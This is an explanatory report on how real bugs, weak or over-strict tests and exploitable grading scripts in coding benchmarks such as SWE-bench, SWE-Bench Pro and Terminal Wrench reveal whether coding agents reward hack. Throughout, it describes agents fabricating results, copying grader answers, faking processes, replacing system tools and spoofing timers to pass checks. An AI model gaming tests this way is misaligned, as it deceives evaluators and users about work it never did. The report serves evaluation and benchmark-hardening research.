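# Real software bugs, flawed tests and vulnerabilities as tests of whether coding agents cheat

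## What is a natural trap in a coding evaluation?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by using tools to read and edit files, run commands and look at the output, deciding what to do next until it declares the job finished. Developers train these agents, and evaluators compare them, largely on tasks that a program can grade. This program is called the verifier, and it is usually a set of tests plus the scripts that run them. Nobody has to read the agent's work to grade it, but the verifier covers only what its author thought to check.

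Reward hacking means earning a high score from a grader without completing the intended task. The idea is older than coding agents. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, takes its definition from papers published in 2016 and 2022. Reward hacking is narrower than "specification gaming", which covers any case where a system follows an instruction literally but doesn't achieve its purpose.

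Thaman (2026) describes a clear example in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. An agent had to prepare data, train a small machine-learning model on it and report the model's performance. The checker looked for a model file with the right name and a report containing three numbers. An agent running on DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker, worked out that it never opened the model file, invented three plausible numbers and saved an empty file. It passed every automated check. In its reasoning, the agent described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Thaman caught the cheating because a second grader, which the agent couldn't access, recomputed the results on hidden data.

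To measure how often agents cheat, an evaluator needs tasks where cheating is possible. A natural trap is an opportunity to cheat that arose by accident in real software, a real test suite or a real benchmark. If the evaluator creates the opportunity on purpose, it is a planted trap. Many known natural traps are in tasks that researchers took from public code repositories.

### One task, from bug report to verdict

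*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the format that most later benchmarks use. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing. OpenAI later had professional developers screen a large sample for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that set in February 2026, but SWE-Bench Pro, which it has since audited as well, uses the same format.

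One of the 500 tasks began with Grosse's *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, a bug report for Django, a framework for building websites. Django compares each new username with a pattern that should admit only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. In Python, the symbol that marks the end of such a pattern also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended with one. Grosse proposed a corrected pattern and called the change trivial.

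The agent receives the text of that report and the repository at its base commit, the snapshot from before the fix. It works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot damage anything outside. SWE-bench's maintainers build one for each task, with the old version of the project already installed. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes an honest run on this task. The agent identifies the faulty symbol, finds the two validators that use it, confirms that they accept a bad name, edits both patterns and reruns the relevant tests.

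The agent isn't shown the reference patch, which is the human-written fix that Django adopted, or the tests used to grade its work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of these tests. Fail-to-pass tests check whether the agent fixed the bug, so they fail at the base commit and must pass after its edit. Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, pass before the edit and must still pass afterward, to check that it broke nothing else.

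The Linux distribution Debian archives Django's source code, so anyone can see what the fix added to the tests. In Debian's copy of *test_validators.py* from an older release, neither list of forbidden usernames contains a name ending in a line break. Debian's copy from a later release has one in each list. The validators accept those names at the base commit, so the tests fail there and pass after a correct fix. Other tests in the same file, such as the one checking that Django refuses an all-digit password, are regression tests, which check that the fix hasn't broken existing behaviour. The median SWE-bench task has 51 regression tests.

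*Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an automatic grading process in which a script applies the agent's patch, runs the tests, saves their output to a log and uses another small program to read "pass" or "fail" from the log. The agent succeeds only if the patch applies and every test in both groups passes.

The format allows solutions that differ from the original. Grosse had suggested replacing the symbols at both ends of the pattern, but Django's developers found that the first was harmless and replaced only the last. An agent that followed Grosse's suggestion would still pass, because the tests check which names the pattern accepts, not how it is written. The format also catches honest mistakes. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, Jimenez and colleagues found that a model edited the right function but treated a certain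 setting as always on, so its code failed a test with the setting off.

### Where an accidental flaw can sit

In the Django task, both of the new forbidden usernames have a letter just before the line break, so a patch that refused line breaks after letters but allowed them after digits would pass both tests and leave part of the bug in place. A wrong solution that the verifier accepts is a false positive. It doesn't have to involve cheating, because an agent can write an incomplete fix in good faith. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes ordinary false positives, which come from incomplete or misaligned tests, from reward hacking, which also depends on how the agent obtained the pass. A weak test becomes a temptation when the agent can see or guess it and write code to pass it instead of fixing the issue. This is one reason to hide the tests. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates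 AI models, hid them when it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real programming issues, and judged that this made reward hacking much less likely.

The grading script can be faulty even when the tests are good. It has to run code that the agent wrote, and that code may interfere with the grading. *Multi-step SWE* therefore treats every submission as potentially hostile. It runs submissions under an account that can neither write the score nor read the expected answers, and it shuts down the agent's processes before computing the result. When the task is to upgrade a web application, the script gets the version from the running application and ignores the one in the configuration file. Many scripts lack such precautions, and Terminal Wrench, a public dataset, collects hackable environments and records of the exploits.

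Other software surrounds both: the testing framework, the libraries, the operating system and the network settings. If the agent can alter a library that the verifier relies on, it can alter the measurement. In tasks about speed, *Multi-step SWE* guards against this by building the reference library and the timing tool itself. The surrounding software may also contain security holes, including ones already listed in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities (CVEs).

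Copies of the fix may also be left where the agent can find them. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that people who build these tasks usually copy a project's entire history and then rewind it to the base commit. Rewinding only moves a pointer, so the later commits, which may include the fix, stay in the repository's internal storage until somebody deletes them. Another copy may be elsewhere on the disk, in a newer version of the same package, or online. If the agent finds the known fix by any of these routes during the task, it is called run-time leakage.

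Training contamination is a separate problem, in which the model saw the task or its fix during training and can recall it even if nothing in the sandbox leaks it. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash, given only the Django task's identifier, reproduced the corrected username pattern and the line numbers of the change.

### Natural, planted and impossible

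With a planted trap, the evaluator knows in advance where the opportunity to cheat is and what taking it looks like. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hide an answer file near a puzzle and flag any attempt to open it, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the method to 89 command-line tasks. Thaman's machine-learning task is also a planted trap, because someone added its shortcuts, though they imitate ones found in real projects.

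Another kind of purpose-built task has no honest solution. According to the summary in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), ImpossibleBench alters tasks so that no program can satisfy both the written specification and the tests, so any pass is proof of an exploit. Luo and colleagues grant that purpose-built tasks of both kinds give cleaner evidence, but point out that they do not directly address the benchmarks whose scores people already publish and compare.

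Natural traps do address those benchmarks, but the evaluator has to work out afterwards where the flaw is, what counts as exploiting it, and whether an honest agent might run into it by accident, because nobody wrote these things down.

### Can an agent hack the task, and does it?

An agent's capability to hack a task is easily confused with its propensity to do so. To test capability directly, evaluators can tell the agent to look for an exploit and see whether it succeeds. A hack produced this way is called an elicited hack. Propensity is whether the agent cheats when it has only the ordinary task and no hint that a shortcut exists, and a hack under those conditions is called a spontaneous hack.

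The answers can lie far apart. BenchJack, an auditing system that hunts for exploits, scored almost perfectly on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks, according to Luo and colleagues. That is alarming news about the benchmarks and says very little about what an agent would do on an ordinary working day. In Thaman's experiments, 13 models faced the same tasks with the same tools, and the share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The opportunities were identical, so the difference lies in the models. (Each model had only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so small gaps between models mean little.)

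The vocabulary is not settled. Thaman files ImpossibleBench under capability, while ImpossibleBench's own subtitle uses the word "propensity".

### Five conditions for measuring propensity

A flaw can show whether an agent is able to cheat and still be useless for measuring its propensity to cheat. To measure propensity, a trap must offer both a real opportunity to cheat and an honest way to complete the task. It must also include a clear rule that the cheat breaks and a way to detect the violation, and it must give no sign that the task is a test. Later sections apply these five conditions to real flaws.

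A real opportunity to cheat is a shortcut that works and that the agent can find. Without one, an agent may have a clean record only because the sandbox gave it no way to cheat. Failed attempts can still be informative. Gui chose 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, then blocked the network and removed the later history. Nearly every model he tested still looked for the fix. This shows that these models will search for an answer, but not whether they would have submitted it as their own work.

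An agent needs a legitimate way to pass because without one it can only fail or cheat, and its choice then may not carry over to normal work. A task can lack a legitimate solution by accident as well as by design. In an example from OpenAI, a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn has a hidden test that passes only if the code gives a warning in one exact wording. The original developers chose that wording in a discussion the agent cannot see, and the issue does not mention a warning. Difficulty also matters when a legitimate solution exists. Roth and colleagues found that, for most models and games, hacking became more frequent as their puzzles got harder, so they report how often a model wins without hacking alongside how often it hacks.

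It is hard to write a clear rule for what counts as cheating. Gui considers it cheating for an agent to search a repository's internal storage for commits that no branch points to, but not to come across later work by chance while browsing the project's history with a routine command. He also counts recall from training as honest work. Other evaluators could reasonably disagree with these judgements. Stating the rule in the prompt removes much of the doubt, and the prompt in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* runs includes an instruction not to modify the tests. But a stated rule also changes the behaviour under study. Roth and colleagues found that an explicit ban on hacking lowered the rate of hacking in all five models they tried, though not to zero.

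Detecting cheating requires the trajectory, the full record of an agent's reasoning, commands and outputs in one run. In the Django task, an agent that copies the reference patch and one that works out the fix itself may submit the same two changed lines, and only the trajectory can distinguish them. In another of Thaman's tasks, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 was supposed to filter a large log file, but it found the grader's precomputed answers in a neighbouring folder and copied them. The output was correct, and the copying was detected from the log of file reads. Luo and colleagues call a pass a violation only if there is evidence of a concrete exploit, that the agent deliberately chose to use it, and that it had a bearing on the grade. They label a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect real work but lacks this evidence.

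The last condition concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Thaman sensibly left every mention of evaluation or oversight out of the prompt, but this may not be enough for mined tasks, because an agent can recognise an old snapshot of a famous project with a single issue attached. One of Gui's agents, stuck on a Linux bug, wrote "It's a benchmark setup" and then searched the repository for the missing fix. GPT-5.2, working on a different Django task, noted in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." An agent that recognises the setup may behave better than it would for a paying user, or it may decide that the norms of ordinary engineering do not apply. Either way, its rate of cheating in the test may be a poor guide to its rate in real use.

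## Do flawed test suites tempt agents to cheat?

Benchmarks built from real repositories contain many weak tests, which accept wrong code and so leave room for shortcuts. They also contain many over-strict tests, which reject correct code and can make it impossible to pass honestly.

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. A programmer stores the largest number so far, starting at zero, and replaces it whenever a larger one appears. The function passes all three tests, returning 3 for (3, 1, 2), 7 for (7, 5) and 9 for (4, 9, 9). But for (−5, −2) it returns 0, which isn't in the list. The programmer and whoever wrote the tests both forgot about negative numbers, so the faulty function passed without anyone cheating.

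OpenAI illustrates over-strict tests with a SWE-bench Verified task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams of a program's classes to reflect type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a helper function called get_annotation, and their tests import it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent solves the problem another way or gives its helper a different name, the test file crashes on the import.

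Tests can also cover work that the task description doesn't mention. In a task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the original pull request fixed three bugs in one function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

The tasks' origins explain these mismatches. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* pointed out that maintainers and contributors often discuss a change at length before accepting it, and that they write the tests to validate that particular change. They have no reason to make the tests fair to someone who has read only the issue.

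### How often tests reject correct code

Before it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality missing from the description, as in the SymPy task. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

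The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model kept failing them. Over-strict tests make such failures more likely. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark. Selecting tasks this way also makes the audit a poor guide to weak tests, since those make a task easier to pass.

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, had similar problems. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these under human supervision and judged 200 broken, while a separate review, with five engineers on each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The two reviews differed most over weak tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

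The benchmark's maintainers then tried to repair it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of all 731 tasks, in which 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking faults flagged by automated audits. The maintainers required each instruction to state every behaviour the hidden tests check, without revealing how the reference patch achieves it. They did not rewrite tests to fit an instruction. When they changed an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch had to solve the new version from the text alone. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark.

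| Defect | What goes wrong | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated test requirement | The tests demand behaviour, names or files missing from the instruction | 119 | 22 |
| Contradiction | The instruction and the tests disagree | 10 | 5 |
| Insufficient tests | The tests miss part of the change, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Solution leakage | The instruction gives away details of the tests or the fix | 18 | 4 |
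| Verifier or environment defect | The grading setup or sandbox decides the score, whatever the agent wrote | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | Rewording and other cases | 15 | 6 |

The 66% overstates how many tasks had bad tests. About half of the 480 tasks had faults in the grading setup or the sandbox, and many of the repairs to those tasks only narrowed which tests the script runs. Unstated requirements and contradictions, which make correct solutions fail, account for 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark.

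A single detail missing from the instruction can make every agent fail. One task, from a security scanner called Vuls, involves listing the applications on a Mac. When the scanner couldn't read an application's name, agents followed the instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample", and no agent had solved the task. Once the instruction included dropping the extension, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved it. Claude Opus 5 now passes 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain in the benchmark. Many of the failures on the old version are therefore poor evidence of what agents can do.

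### How often tests accept wrong code

Weak tests, which accept bad code, are harder to count than tests that reject good code. Somebody may investigate when good code fails, but bad code that passes is scored as a success. One of the two audits behind SWE-Bench Pro V2 looked for this kind of evidence only in failed runs. The other compared instructions, tests and reference patches without running anything.

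Together, they led Dan and colleagues to classify 34 tasks as having insufficient tests. In one, from a tool called Flipt, the agent has to add a cache, which stores results so the program needn't recompute them. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes. The engineers discarded 33 of the 34 tasks because their procedure did not include writing new tests.

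Many weak tests survived the repair. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the 642 remaining tasks, once seeing only what the agent sees and once also seeing the tests. For 23 of them, it produced wrong patches that passed the tests. For each task, the wrong patch fails an extra test that the reference patch passes. One of the 23 tasks calls for a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, but Claude's patch rejects only the two arguments that the tests try.

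Rajan's main audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue, the relevant tests and the start of the reference patch, and had to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. A passing patch counted only if it behaved differently from the reference patch when both ran on the same inputs. By this measure, a wrong patch passed the tests for 11 tasks (22.4%).

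The first version of the audit, from June 2026, gave 25–28.5% across SWE-bench Verified and a training set called R2E-Gym, and later work cites that range. That version did not compare behaviour in this way. When Rajan added the comparison, three of the 14 SWE-bench tasks dropped out because the only patches that passed were the correct fix, even though the attacker had meant to write wrong ones. On R2E-Gym, the revised count is between two and four of 16 tasks.

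These rates depend heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong, so they don't give a single measure of how weak a test suite is. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share on the same 49 tasks rises to 57.8%, and it falls to 32.0% when that model can't see the reference patch. These figures count any difference in behavior from the reference as wrong, though some differences are harmless. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the three figures to 8.2%, 21.8% and 10.2%.

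All of these hacks were elicited from a model that had read the tests and been told to defeat them. An ordinary agent hasn't seen the tests and has no such instructions. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined what ordinary agents submit, using 4,487 passing runs by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks. For each run, an auditing agent listed the requirements in the task description, looked for any that the patch might violate and wrote tests for them. A test counted against the patch only if the reference solution passed it, the patch failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour it checked.

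By that standard, 1,545 of the passing runs (34.4%) were wrong. Counting them as failures lowers the agents' overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The share of passing runs that were wrong was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. DeepSWE's high figure is surprising because it uses handwritten tests to avoid the weaknesses of tests from pull requests. But its tasks are long, which gives a patch more requirements to miss.

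Rajan arrived at a much lower figure for DeepSWE. Of 1,344 passing patches from its public leaderboard, 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference on something the instructions stated, which is close to Yao and colleagues' figure. Rajan then had two models judge which of these differences were real errors, and they agreed on 47. A stricter review confirmed 12, or 0.9% of the passing patches, which Rajan describes as a lower bound. The two audits used different models and slightly different versions of the benchmark, but much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as an error. Both audits relied on models to decide that, with no human labels to check their judgements against.

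Weak tests are also hard to fix automatically. When Rajan asked a model to write new tests that would reject the known wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the reference patch. Some had wrong import paths, for instance, or asserted the opposite of what the documentation says. If someone had added these tests unchecked, correct solutions would have failed.

### What a model learns from weak tests

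Weak tests may matter more in training than in evaluation. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. A suite that accepts a particular wrong program once will accept it every time. A model could therefore learn to exploit this weakness without ever reading the tests.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether this happens. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the design and the main criteria in writing before there were any results. Two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, trained on the same 250 short Python exercises from a collection called MBPP, and only the reward differed. One copy was rewarded for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per exercise. The other was rewarded for passing a separate set of automatically generated tests from an extension called MBPP+,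 about 105 per exercise.

Both copies trained for 400 steps, and Zhang repeated the comparison five times with different random seeds. The training method, GRPO, samples eight answers to each exercise and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Zhang then tested both copies on 292 exercises that neither had trained on, and graded all their answers with the larger kind of test suite.

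The copy with the stronger tests was ahead by 0.20 percentage points. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5-point threshold Zhang had set in advance for a harmful effect. Both copies improved on the original model, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the small gap. But the experiment can't show that the effect is zero, because five repetitions are too few to reliably detect a gap of around half a point.

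Yet the weak tests had rewarded a lot of wrong code. The copy that trained on them collected 8.37 points more reward than the other, with no matching gain in ability. In 2,821 cases, it was rewarded for an answer that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang audited every case and confirmed that 47.57% contained wrong code (with an uncertainty range from 36% to 61%). In the rest, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the exercise ruled out or required a different convention, or the answer ran into time or memory limits. Treating every failure on the extra tests as a bug would have roughly doubled the count of wrong answers.

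The wrong rewards could also be predicted before training. Zhang sampled 16 answers per exercise from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. Exercises with a higher share tended to produce more wrong rewards during training (rank correlation 0.80). On exercises that looked leaky beforehand, 45.9% of the rewarded answers failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

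That pattern already suggests that the errors were there before training, and Zhang looked for signs that the model had learned to exploit them. If it had, the share of rewards going to such answers should have grown, but it stayed level from the first steps. The model should also have repeated any trick it had found, but all 55 confirmed wrong programs in the exercise with the most persistent errors were different. A search for typical signs of hacking found none.

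The most telling check used models that had not trained on these tests. Zhang collected their answers to 11 exercises where the same wrong output kept recurring, and kept only the answers that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On nine of the 11 exercises, these models gave the recurring wrong output at least as often as the trained models did. So the weak tests had selected mistakes that the model was already making, and there is no sign that training taught it new ones.

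The way GRPO assigns rewards helps to explain this. When a group of eight contains both a correct answer and a wrong one that passes, both earn the same reward, so the score doesn't favour the wrong one. The model still had some opportunity to learn exploitation, though it didn't do so. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing answer, every answer that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, so GRPO reinforced only wrong answers.

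This part of the analysis was exploratory, unlike the result on the 292 unseen exercises, but it has held up fairly well. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and confirmed wrong code in 45.37% and 62.78% of the corresponding cases. Doubling the training to 800 steps did not increase exploitation in either model. The test was sensitive enough to make this convincing for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, but it would probably have missed a modest rise in Llama-3.2-1B.

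A larger doubt is that these models have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and wrote single short programs. They had no repository to search and no long task in which to discover what the tests miss. *SpecBench* (2026) gives some reason to expect different behaviour from larger agents. Its agents develop software using visible tests as feedback, and are then scored on hidden tests. According to Zhang's summary, the gap between the two scores grows by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* calls this the "reward hacking gap", but an honest agent that overlooks a requirement widens it too. The result shows that visible tests are a worse guide to quality for longer programs, but not how much of the gap is due to deliberate cheating.

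### When a flaw becomes a trap

The programmer whose function returned 0 for negative numbers made an honest mistake that the three tests didn't catch. A different programmer might have read the tests and written a function that recognises those three lists and returns 3, 7 and 9. Both functions get the same mark, but only the second programmer cheated. A weak test measures an agent's honesty only if the agent has noticed or at least guessed at the weakness.

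The wrong patches that pass tests in published audits are a mixture of cheating and honest mistakes. Rajan checked 873 of the runs used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had kept these runs because the patches passed their tests, but Rajan judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. One patch contains a special case for the exact input that a test uses, and another detects the tests' random numbers and looks up the answers in a table. Either would be hard to write by accident. But another of the 60 loads only 400 of the 589 components it should, which could easily be a slip. In a separate training set, Rajan found two tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the issue earned full reward.

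Yao and colleagues describe two passing runs that appear to fall on either side of this line. In one, the agent had to make Navidrome, a music server, keep track of each album's image files. It added a field for them to the program but, in what looks like a plain omission, never created the database column to store it. The only graded test checks that the server finds the image files in a folder, which doesn't require a database.

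The other task, from the book catalogue Open Library, involves moving users' notes between records and reporting how many moves failed because of a conflict. The agent's code abandons the whole operation at the first conflict and reports one failure, however many conflicts there are. The hidden test contains exactly one conflict, so the code passes. Yao and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, but they add that the words "one failure" in the task description could suggest abandoning the whole operation. They make no claim about what the model intended or knew about the test. Without evidence that the agent had worked out what the test contained, an evaluator can't tell whether it cheated or misread the task.

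Sometimes the agent does leave evidence. In a DeepSWE task that involves compressing data, one agent cut bytes off the end of the compressed file to make it smaller than another file. This made the compressed file invalid, but the test compared only the sizes. A comment in the agent's code reads "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". The agent plainly knew it was meeting the size requirement by breaking the file.

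Poor work can also pass without any deception. *AgentLens* (2026) classifies 10.7% of passing runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks as "lucky passes", most of which involve either an incomplete implementation or trial and error until something works. Luo and colleagues describe a run in which the agent wrote the seven requested tests but put them in a new file, when the grading criteria called for an existing one. They treat this as a problem with the task or its grading rather than cheating, because nothing in the trajectory shows the agent trying to exploit a known weakness.

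An agent can benefit from a weak hidden test without knowing it, so the 34.4% and 6.9% figures are much better evidence of how reliable the scores are than of how often agents cheat.

Over-strict tests create a different kind of pressure, because an agent that has done the work properly and keeps failing has an obvious reason to look for another way to pass. According to *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), hacking in recent benchmarks concentrates more on problems with defective tests, such as checkers that reject valid solutions, than on hard problems with clear specifications. Difficulty probably also matters, since Roth and colleagues found more hacking on harder puzzles.

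A flawed test can tempt an agent to cheat during a run only if the agent knows it is failing. If an over-strict test is hidden, the agent submits its honest fix, believes it has finished and scores zero, without any pressure to cheat. Having seen the answer before helps an agent pass such a test. One Django task requires a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 remembered it from Django's release notes. During training, pressure to cheat can build up even when the tests are hidden, because the honest solution gets no reward on any attempt.

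An agent that could see the tests in the pylint task would find the missing function name there and could use it, which most people would consider reasonable. Its behavior is harder to judge when the instruction and the tests contradict each other. Dan and colleagues discarded a task whose instruction specifies one type of input while the graded test supplies another. An agent that sees both has to decide which to follow, much as in the tasks that ImpossibleBench alters on purpose. Following the test might be cheating, or it might be a sensible guess that the instruction is out of date. Only 15 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks had a contradiction as their main defect, so this source would supply few such cases.

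How unfair a flawed test is depends partly on what else the agent is allowed to do. In a workplace, it could tell somebody that the test is broken. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* examines whether giving agents a way to report a defect reduces hacking. It also cites an OpenAI post-mortem of hacking outside benchmarks, which listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four contributing patterns. OpenAI proposes rewarding agents during training for identifying a broken task and stopping safely. An agent with that option can respond honestly to an over-strict test even if it can't pass it honestly.

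## Which grading scripts have turned out to be exploitable?

An agent can pass a weak hidden test by luck, but flaws in some grading scripts let it pass deliberately without knowing what the tests contain. Some scripts rely on a file, program or message that the agent can change. Others check only for a superficial sign of success, such as a running process with the right name, which the agent can produce without completing the task.

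One task in SETA, a large collection of automatically generated command-line exercises, has both faults. It involves a server that runs browser tests and has to take screenshots at three screen sizes. The agent must install and configure a virtual display so that a standard query tool lists all three sizes. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways agents passed the task.

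In one hack, the agent built empty software packages with the required names, so the system listed them as installed. In another, it started a dummy process that looked like the display server and created files that made the startup appear to succeed. In the third, it replaced the query tool with a script that printed the three sizes. None of these hacks creates a display, so a browser would have nothing to draw on. Checking that the query tool is genuine would stop only the third hack, because the first two fake other signs of success and leave the tool alone.

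Tests that measure speed can be exploited in a similar way. In KernelBench, agents write fast code for graphics processors, and the grading script times that code with an ordinary Python function. The agent's code can replace this function and make slow code look infinitely fast. The score is the reference version's running time divided by the agent's, so an agent can also raise it by slowing the reference down. One agent did this and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times.

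That agent had permission to read the grading script. Agents without that permission attempted the same task 49 times and never found the trick. So a real flaw may not tempt ordinary agents, because it is too hard for them to find.

### The search behind Terminal Wrench

While reviewing tasks for a benchmark, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (*Terminal Wrench*, 2026) noticed that an agent could bypass more than 15% of the verifiers. They then searched five public benchmarks of command-line tasks: the original Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Pro, OpenThoughts-TB-dev and SETA. Together these contain 1,860 different tasks, 1,376 of them from SETA.

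In the first stage, the researchers added an instruction to each task that told the agent to find a shortcut past the verifier instead of doing the intended work. They ran over 40,000 trials with several models and several wordings of the instruction. Another language model then classified each run as a serious exploit, a minor hack, an honest solution or a failure. The researchers found at least one hack for 395 tasks.

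In the second stage, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made further attempts at those 395 tasks. After automatic classification and some manual checks, the researchers confirmed that 331 environments (each a task with its sandbox and grading script) were hackable. The dataset contains 6,289 runs by agents told to hack. Of these, 3,632 are hacks, 1,216 are honest solutions and 1,441 earned no reward.

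The labels depend heavily on the model that assigned them. According to Zhong and colleagues' paper, the same research group manually checked the first 49 environments labeled as having a hack and found no false positives. This suggests that those environments are hackable, but most of the environments were not checked.

The share of hackable tasks ranged from 12.9% in OpenThoughts-TB-dev to 24.0% in Terminal-Bench-Pro. SETA's share was 17.5%, but SETA is so large that it supplied 241 of the 331 hackable environments. Almost three quarters of these accidental flaws are therefore in SETA's machine-generated exercises, not in software that people use.

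Bercovich and colleagues gave each hack one or more of these labels:

| Exploit category | Hacks | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Submits work that passes the tests but contains no real logic |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Makes up the expected output without computing it |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | Follows the letter of the instruction but not its intent |
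| Structural extraction | 529 | Reads the grading script or the answers |
| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaces or alters system programs or standard libraries |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Uses a trivially simple method that happens to pass |
| Mutable input tampering | 322 | Changes shared data by an indirect route |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | Adds unused code to satisfy a check that only reads the text |
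| Metric spoofing | 236 | Manipulates timers, counters or scores |
| Security downgrading | 80 | Weakens security while reporting that it complied |
| Deceptive rationalization | 38 | Presents the exploit as legitimate behaviour |

Most of these hacks did not require attacking the grader. Hollow implementations alone account for 62% of them. The three labels that describe changes to something the grader relies on (binary hijacking, mutable input tampering and metric spoofing) cover at most 27%.

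*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the same search. One agent had to make a service wait for a disk to become available. It put the required setting in a comment, where the verifier's text search found it but the system ignored it. Another had to write a script to monitor disk health, and its script reported each disk as good or bad based on the name of the disk's data file. A third had to write a script to copy a disk image, but its script only gave the original a second name. The verifier checked that the copy existed and matched the original byte for byte, which is always true of two names for the same file.

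These examples meet some of the conditions for measuring propensity better than others. The agents had a real opportunity to cheat, and many of the environments have a legitimate solution, since the dataset also contains 2,352 successful honest runs. What counts as cheating is less clear. Replacing a system tool with a fake obviously does, but a "trivially simple method that happens to pass" might be a reasonable engineering choice if the task description doesn't rule it out.

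### Three totals from the same runs

Later papers by largely the same researchers give different totals for the number of hackable environments.

| Source | From SETA | From the other four benchmarks | Total | Tasks searched | Share given or implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 241 | 90 | 331 | 1,860 | 18% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 238 | 85 | 323 | 1,968 | 16% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 238 | 171 | 409 | 1,860 | 22% |

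Part of the difference comes from how the tasks were counted. The five benchmarks add up to 1,968 tasks, but only 1,860 are distinct, because Terminal-Bench 2.0 shares 88 tasks with the original Terminal-Bench and OpenThoughts-TB-dev shares another 20. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates from the hackable environments but still divided by 1,968. Dividing their 323 hackable environments by 1,860 gives 17%, very close to Bercovich and colleagues' figure.

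The rise to 409 is harder to explain. Zeng and colleagues have the same number of SETA environments as Zhong and colleagues, but twice as many from the other benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the three papers count 14, 13 and 47 of the 89 tasks as hackable.

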